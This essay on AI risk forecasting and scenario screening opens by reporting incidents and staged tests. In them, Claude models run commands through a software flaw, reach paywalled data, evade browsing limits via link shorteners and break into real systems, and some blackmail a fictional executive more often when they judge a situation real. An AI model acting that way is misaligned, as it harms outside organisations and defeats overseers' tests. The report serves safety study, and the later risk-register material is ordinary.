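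The tip supports a broader, less dramatic prediction, that a model with web access will sometimes take consequential actions without recognising that they matter. The other incidents in the report also fit this prediction. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that a website kept behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Anthropic says the effects were minimal. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but Philadelphia police confirmed that the site had labelled the tip as spam and that it never reached an investigator. The police were angrier about the delay. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the submission.

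Haiku 4.5 had done very well on an earlier staged test, in which a model learns that an executive plans to replace it and finds material it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 often did so. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* covers the company's later claim that it has removed the behaviour, with a perfect score for Haiku 4.5. But Anthropic had not trusted that model's results. Its system card, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces, explains that the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, so its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real emergency. Blackmail and form-filling are different problems, so the false tip doesn't contradict the perfect score, but it does show that passing one dramatic scenario is weak evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary work.

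The most careful criticism of this research comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their *Lessons from a Chimp* compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were attached to their animals and read too much into striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". They also lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Summerfield and colleagues see the same problems in work on scheming, and they ask for control conditions, precise hypotheses and less talk of what a model "wants" or "knows".

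Control conditions would make it much easier to tell why a model misbehaved. If a model told to pursue its goal at all costs resorts to blackmail, a tester should check what it does without that instruction and when blackmail wouldn't help it. Without these checks, the tester can't rule out that the model was obeying the instruction or continuing a story whose ending seemed obvious. Summerfield and colleagues criticise claims about why a model did something. Their criticism gives no reason to think the behaviour can't occur outside a test, and they don't dismiss that possibility.

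Anthropic's researchers describe a 2026 round of staged tests in which models altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript. They argue that such cases turn an abstract threat model into something developers can measure. This seems right, since a staged test is a decent way to find out that a failure can happen, although it is a poor way to estimate how often it does.

It is even harder to estimate how likely a behaviour is in real use when the model can recognise a test. In a 2025 simulation, Anthropic instructed Claude to decide whether it was in a test or in real use before it acted. Claude blackmailed a fictional executive in 55.1% of the runs it labelled real and 6.5% of those it labelled a test. Anthropic also said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

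Suppose that in 96% of staged scenarios, a model considered that it might be under test. Staged testing could still be useful, because considering a possibility is not the same as believing it. A tester would also need to know how often the model has the same thought during real work. If the rate there is also 96%, the thought can't explain a difference in behaviour between the two settings, and good behaviour in tests should mostly carry over. If the rate is only 2%, the test results could be badly misleading.

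Even if a model misbehaves only because it thinks the situation is a game, it may be mistaken and act on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet, and the systems were real.

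Unlike most collections of incidents, this assessment includes a count of the cases where nothing happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the break-ins, or about 1 in 47,000. The fourth was in a batch of transcripts it had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. The larger search implies a much lower rate, but most of those models probably had no way to reach a real system, so the smaller search is a better guide to the risk. Somebody at Anthropic had presumably judged that the simulations were sealed.

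### Fears that did not come true

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. More countries than usual were about to hold elections, and almost anyone could now make a convincing fake recording of a politician. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary.

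The predicted flood of AI-made election disinformation did not come. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. He found no evidence that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan, the critics of extinction probabilities, reviewed cases from around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half involved no attempt to deceive, such as candidates using AI to translate their speeches. In the other half, people could have cheaply made something equally misleading without AI.

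The prediction was right about the technology but wrong about its effect, because a shortage of fakes had never limited political lies. People mostly believe and share what supports the side they are already on, and a crudely edited clip does that as well as a perfect one.

Deepfakes may still have had a small effect on votes in 2024, which would be almost impossible to detect. Twenty technology companies agreed that February to look for deceptive AI content about elections, and their precautions may have helped. The results also reflect only that year's tools and habits. But people who expected deepfakes to decide elections in 2024 were wrong, and they could give the excuse that "it will happen next time" after every failed prediction.

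An older example is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several passable paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first released only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers reported that the company had built something too dangerous to release, and many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, then the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

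OpenAI's 2019 warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself, which went off topic too often to be of much use to a propagandist. The broader warning about mass-produced, plausible text has held up better. In 2025, several generations of models later, worthless security reports of this kind overwhelmed curl's volunteers. A critic in 2019 could have been right that GPT-2 was harmless but wrong to dismiss the whole worry as silly.

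The mistake also did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for a model that some of them could have rebuilt, and some people mocked OpenAI. The greater harm may have been to OpenAI's credibility, if people remembered GPT-2 when they heard the company's later warnings.

### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of these outcomes settles who is right about catastrophe. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about it. The worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If the experts' 20% risk were spread evenly over the century, three years without a catastrophe would still be about 99% likely. The lack of a catastrophe since the project is therefore almost no evidence for either side, and it is even weaker evidence if the danger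 lies mostly in systems that don't exist yet.

The participants looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Answering one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. Forecasters' track records don't settle the disagreement either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor predictions of AI progress are a reason to doubt their low estimates of extinction risk, but they don't show that the experts' higher estimates are correct.

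The record can change the figures for individual steps. In the invented five-step chain from the previous section, the first step, that developers build a system that can outplan people, was put at 50%. Someone impressed by the forecasts that AI systems overtook might raise it to 75%. The fourth step, that people fail to stop the system, was put at 30%. Someone impressed by how little came of election deepfakes, and by how hard the novices found the laboratory work, might think the world is more resistant than it looks and lower that to 20%. The two changes would cancel out, leaving the total at 0.9%. Two people could accept everything in this section and still disagree, depending on which of the surprises they think will generalise.

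The elections and the laboratory trial are also weaker evidence about the fourth step than they seem, because both involved people using AI as a tool, not an AI system working against the people in charge of it. The break-ins come closer, since models got into real systems, but those models were following their testers' instructions and treating the task as an exercise.

People could discover the false alarms here at little risk. OpenAI could release GPT-2 one size at a time and watch what people did with it, Active Site could use a harmless virus, and a country that survives one election can hold another. Nobody can test the last step of an extinction scenario on a small scale, so evidence about such scenarios has to come from their early steps, where forecasters have so far erred mainly by expecting too little.

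## How can a screening process recover the risks it drops?

To miss fewer risks, a team has to write down more possible failures and keep track of the scenarios it removes, because it can only recheck what it has recorded. Most of these methods take little effort, but there isn't much direct evidence of how many real risks they recover.

### Getting more failures onto the list

The easiest change is to reword the question. Derbyshire and colleagues found that asking people for "surprising" extremes instead of "plausible" ones widened their ranges for house prices. But this only widens the range for a quantity that someone has already chosen. It wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to think of a different kind of failure, such as a clock that locks a drug cabinet.

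The guide words in a HAZOP study are better suited to that. The hospital committee would start from something the system is meant to do, such as "the cabinet opens for a nurse with a valid badge", and apply each word to it. With "no", the cabinet stays shut. With "late", it opens after a delay, and with "other than", it opens for the wrong person. The committee would write down every answer before anyone judges whether it could happen, so an odd failure would at least get recorded.

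With STPA, the committee would first draw the system's control structure, which shows what controls the lock and what information each controller relies on. The cabinet's software decides whether to unlock by comparing the badge's expiry date with today's date, which it gets from the clock service. The committee would then ask what happens if each piece of information is wrong, and would soon consider the case where the clock service gives the wrong date.

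These methods take a lot of time. A system with 40 intended actions and seven guide words produces 280 questions. If each question takes five minutes, a team of five would spend about 117 person-hours on them. Most of the answers will be dull, and a tired team may start skipping the strange questions, which brings the plausibility filter back.

The case for guide words rests mainly on their long use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, describes how the aerospace and chemical industries refined such methods and made them part of regulation. That history shows that engineers find the methods workable, but it doesn't show how many hazards they miss. The paper also warns that a general-purpose AI system can fail in far more ways than a reactor, so its failures are harder to list in advance.

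In one adaptation for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask how the system could do harm by being good at something and how it could do harm by being bad at it. They trace pathways forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms. Working backwards is useful because assessors can start from a harm before anyone has thought of its cause.

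In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why. This mainly brings out failures that people think of but don't mention. Because everyone assumes the project failed, members can explain how without having to argue that failure is likely. In experiments published in 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people gave longer explanations for an outcome when they were told it was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future seemed to matter much less.

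Longer explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, so this is only indirect support. *Prototypical prospection* suggests another reason the exercise might work. It argues that people imagine future events in more typical terms than past ones, partly because real history limits how they can picture the past. Treating a failure as past might therefore help people imagine less typical failures. But an imagined failure has no real history to supply unusual details, so a premortem may bring only some of that benefit.

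A team can also take the results of a premortem too seriously. Markman and Dyczewski describe in *Mental Simulation* how imagining past and future events helps people identify causes and obstacles, but looking back can strengthen hindsight bias and looking ahead can distort estimates of how likely an event is. A premortem takes perhaps an hour and seems well worth trying to extend a list of risks, but the team should estimate the probabilities separately.

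### Estimating the damage before the likelihood

A longer list still needs cutting. If the team starts by asking how likely each scenario is, the unfamiliar ones will do badly, however much damage they could cause. It could instead estimate the damage first. The rule p × L × r > c can be rearranged to give the probability above which a study is worthwhile:

p > c / (L × r)

Suppose a study costs $5,000 and would avert 10% of the expected loss from an accident. The study is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 1 in 20 for a $1 million loss, or above 1 in 200,000 for a $10 billion loss. In the second case, the team only has to decide whether it can be confident that the chance is below 1 in 200,000, which doesn't require a precise estimate. People's record of judging extreme odds suggests that they should rarely claim such confidence on intuition alone.

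The support for this approach comes from arithmetic rather than experiments. Its obvious weakness is that anyone can attach an enormous loss to almost any story, as in Hansson's examples of actions that might end in war. The team should therefore ask for a causal pathway before it accepts a loss figure. At this stage, a high figure should justify only a brief first check.

An American terrorism insurance programme already has insurers estimate damage without first asking how likely the event is. One exercise describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium. Given the amount of explosive and the wind direction, insurers estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

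### Different people for writing and judging

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes extending this exercise to AI. An agency, which could be a government body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. Separate underwriters, who are experienced in pricing risks, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. They also follow real events and update their estimates for those. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for the total known risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on another story.

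The proposal is meant to correct the underestimate that results when analysts consider only what has already happened. In the simplest version of its mathematical model, an analyst who doesn't take part in the exercise underestimates the yearly loss from an imagined type of event by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Here λ is how often the event happens per year, ξ is the average loss, and π is the chance that the analyst would have taken it into account anyway. For an event that happens once in 1,000 years and costs $2 billion, the expected loss is $2 million a year. If π is 1 in 4, the analyst's estimate is too low by $1.5 million a year.

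This result follows largely from the model's assumptions that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero and that the other analyst can't produce a better estimate than theirs. Carpenter and colleagues relax the first assumption by considering underwriters who are as frightened as the writers. In that case the exercise can exaggerate a risk, and an analyst who never heard the story may do better. They haven't run the procedure for AI, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

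Separating the two jobs is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. The writers can describe something strange without defending its probability, and the underwriters, who have no attachment to the story, can decide that it will almost never happen. A small team could do something similar by having half its members write the scenarios and the other half screen them. This takes more people, and it works less well if everyone has the same training and knows of the same accidents.

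The proposal also calls for rich detail, which helps with estimating losses but makes probabilities harder to judge. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner and time is practically zero, so an underwriter who took the story literally would dismiss it. One who found the details convincing might overestimate the probability, as people did with the Californian earthquake. It would be safer to ask for the loss from the specific story and the probability of the whole class, such as any radioactive bomb in any American city.

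Each round costs money for writing and underwriting. Carpenter and colleagues would continue as long as the expected value of the next round's better estimates and prevention ideas covers that cost. Publishing a story also carries a security risk because it might give someone harmful ideas. They suggest keeping some stories private in case an AI system with harmful goals chose methods that people hadn't prepared for, although secrecy would make it harder for others to check the work.

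### What a minister did with the probabilities

A table of probabilities and losses is useful only if someone acts on it. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes what happened when the two men gave something similar to the Israeli government. Zvi Lanir led a research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was one of the two psychologists who later described the conjunction fallacy.

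Israel's intelligence services failed to foresee the 1973 war, in which more than 2,300 Israeli soldiers died. In early 1975, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger was trying to arrange an agreement between Israel and Egypt, and he passed on the CIA's view that failure would have dire consequences. Israeli Foreign Minister Yigal Alon was sceptical and wanted his own analysis.

Members of Lanir's office separately nominated events that might keep a leader awake at night, and the team cut these to 22, including all-out war with Syria and Israel's expulsion from the United Nations. Nineteen people then estimated the chance that each event would happen by the end of the year, first if the talks succeeded and then if they failed. Some were intelligence analysts with access to secret information and others were academics or ministry staff, but the two groups' answers did not differ systematically.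 Each interview lasted about three hours, and the team finished a report of under 2,000 words within a week.

Neither of the report's main readers took much interest in the numbers. When the ministry's director-general learned how much failed talks would raise the chance of war with Syria, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." A 10 percent increase in the chance of all-out war is enormous. Alon called the probabilities "interesting", but said the report was unusually helpful because a few of its judgments and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder.

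The numbers also had a flaw that nobody noticed for about 30 years. The experts thought that failed talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance that the governments of Jordan or Saudi Arabia would fall. Since a war would threaten those governments, Lanir and Kahneman concluded that the experts had considered only the direct effects of failed talks.

They call this "certainly a mistake", but it may have been a small one. If a war made a government 30 percentage points more likely to fall, a 10-point rise in the chance of war would make it only three points more likely to fall. An expert giving round numbers could easily leave that out.

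The flaw matters more for how the team chose its list. The team had removed any event that all its members agreed the talks would not affect. If they too were thinking only of direct effects, they would have removed events that failed talks could cause by leading to a war, and the experts would never have seen those events.

Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis after seeing how little the readers cared about the numbers. But the experts said that having to answer precise questions had made them rethink their views, and Lanir and Kahneman still believe that a change or disagreement in such estimates can be informative even when the estimates are poor. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests a simple way to improve any screening report. Its readers could write down their own estimates before reading it, and the report could begin with the scenarios where they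 and the screeners disagree most.

### A register of dropped scenarios

A team will drop most of the scenarios on its list, whatever screening method it uses. It can keep a register of the dropped scenarios, recording for each one the reason, the evidence and the event that would reopen it. The register is meant to catch risks that were reasonable to drop at the time but became real when something changed. For the Ariane guidance software, engineers might have recorded that Ariane 4 could not reach the velocity that would cause an overflow, and that the question should be reopened if anyone put the software on a rocket with a different flight path.

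The event that reopens a dropped risk has to be specific enough for someone to notice it. With a condition like "Reopen if new evidence appears," nobody knows what to watch for. Each entry also needs a named person to do the watching, which takes most of the effort, since writing the entry takes only a few minutes.

Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for mathematical models of AI risk. The people maintaining a model would record the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence and their confidence in it. They would update the model after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack. Workshop participants thought a fixed timetable alone would be too slow in periods of rapid change and wasteful in quiet ones. A yearly review still seems a sensible backstop, because people can miss the event they were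 supposed to watch for.

The paper also describes gaps that a register would not close. Nobody has an objective way to decide when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Since current models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, many of their results may be lower limits on the total risk. A lower limit can help a government compare two precautions, but it can't show that the risk is acceptably small.

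Most models also treat their inputs as independent. Correcting this soon becomes laborious, because five inputs form ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs form 45. Because there are no past catastrophes to check a forecast against, the paper suggests testing parts of a model instead, for example by comparing the model's estimate of how much AI helps a novice hacker with the result of an experiment.

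AI developers publish little of what a register would contain. The AI risk management organisation SaferAI scored the safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first released in December 2025 and since revised. One criterion is whether companies publish their risk models, including those they did not prioritise, with dangerous details removed. Another is whether they justify leaving out a category of risk, with extra credit for stating exactly what would bring it back.

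In the revised version, the median score for identifying risks was 16%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 47%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without solving open research problems. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had left out. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find unknown kinds of risk before releasing a model.

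The assessment covers what companies promise in these documents, not what they do, so it could miss a good risk register that a company keeps privately. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, and it scored a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. SaferAI also criticizes OpenAI for not explaining why the risks it excluded fail its criteria, but this criticism is fairer for persuasion than for nuclear weapons.

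The AI company Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of AI systems copying themselves, because the studies on them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", as quoted in the assessment. Such low strength of knowledge is a reasonable reason to postpone work on a risk, but a poor one to forget it. Cohere's explanation would make a good register entry if it also stated which result, from what kind of study, would lead the company to reconsider.

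Publishing a full register could help attackers or expose a company to lawsuits over a danger it knew about but had not fixed. The workshop participants therefore favoured giving the public a general account and sharing the details with trusted technical bodies. They also suggested legal protection for companies that report a risk in good faith. Without it, a company's lawyers might prefer that it not keep a register.

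### Six scenarios screened twice

Suppose the hospital committee has six scenarios for its drug cabinets. A full study of any one costs $2,000 and would avert half of that scenario's expected loss over the next year. Losses include harm to patients, expressed in money.

The committee first screens by plausibility alone. It keeps the three scenarios that its members have seen or heard of and drops the other three.

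It then tries a revised procedure. Two people who didn't write the scenarios estimate the loss from each. Any dropped scenario that could cost $1 million or more gets a quick check costing $500. The committee then applies the p × L × r rule to all six scenarios and keeps a register of those it drops.

| Scenario | Plausibility alone | Loss | Yearly chance | Value of a study | Revised procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
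| A power cut locks the cabinets for an hour | Keep | $400,000 | 1 in 40 | $5,000 | Keep |
| A staff member steals opioids | Keep | $200,000 | 1 in 10 | $10,000 | Keep |
| A drawer jams during a shift | Keep | $2,000 | 1 in 2 | $500 | Drop |
| A wrong date locks every cabinet | Drop | $20 million | 1 in 500 | $20,000 | Keep |
| A software update mixes up the drugs | Drop | $10 million | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | Drop |
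| Thieves tunnel into the pharmacy | Drop | $150,000 | Below 1 in 40 | Under $1,900 | Drop |

The wrong-date scenario returns because a technician tries a wrong date on a spare cabinet and the cabinet locks every time. If the cabinet had almost always rejected the date, the scenario's yearly chance would have been 1 in 50,000. A study would then have been worth only $200, and the scenario would have stayed in the register.

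For the software update, the supplier shows that a nurse must scan each drug before using it. The 1 in 10,000 figure allows for the supplier being wrong. The committee notes in the entry that it should reopen the scenario if the hospital turns off the scanning. It skips the quick check for the tunnel because a study would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance were above about 1 in 38, and the committee is confident that it isn't.

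By contrast, the jammed drawer passed the first screening because everyone had seen it happen, but it does too little damage to justify a study.

Screening by plausibility alone leads to three studies, which together cost $6,000 and avert $15,500 of expected loss. The revised procedure also leads to three studies, but adds $1,000 for the two quick checks and $300 for estimating losses and keeping the register. It costs $7,300 in total and averts $35,000 of expected loss, $19,500 more than screening by plausibility alone.

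The gain is that large only because one of the two quick checks found something. In a real hospital most checks would find nothing, so the break-even success rate is more useful to know. Bringing back a scenario like the wrong date is worth $18,000 after the cost of its study, so $500 checks pay for themselves if at least 1 in 36 brings back a scenario of that value. A committee with 200 severe scenarios in its register would spend $100,000 checking them all and would need to bring back six to cover the cost. It could check 40 first and see whether any are brought back.
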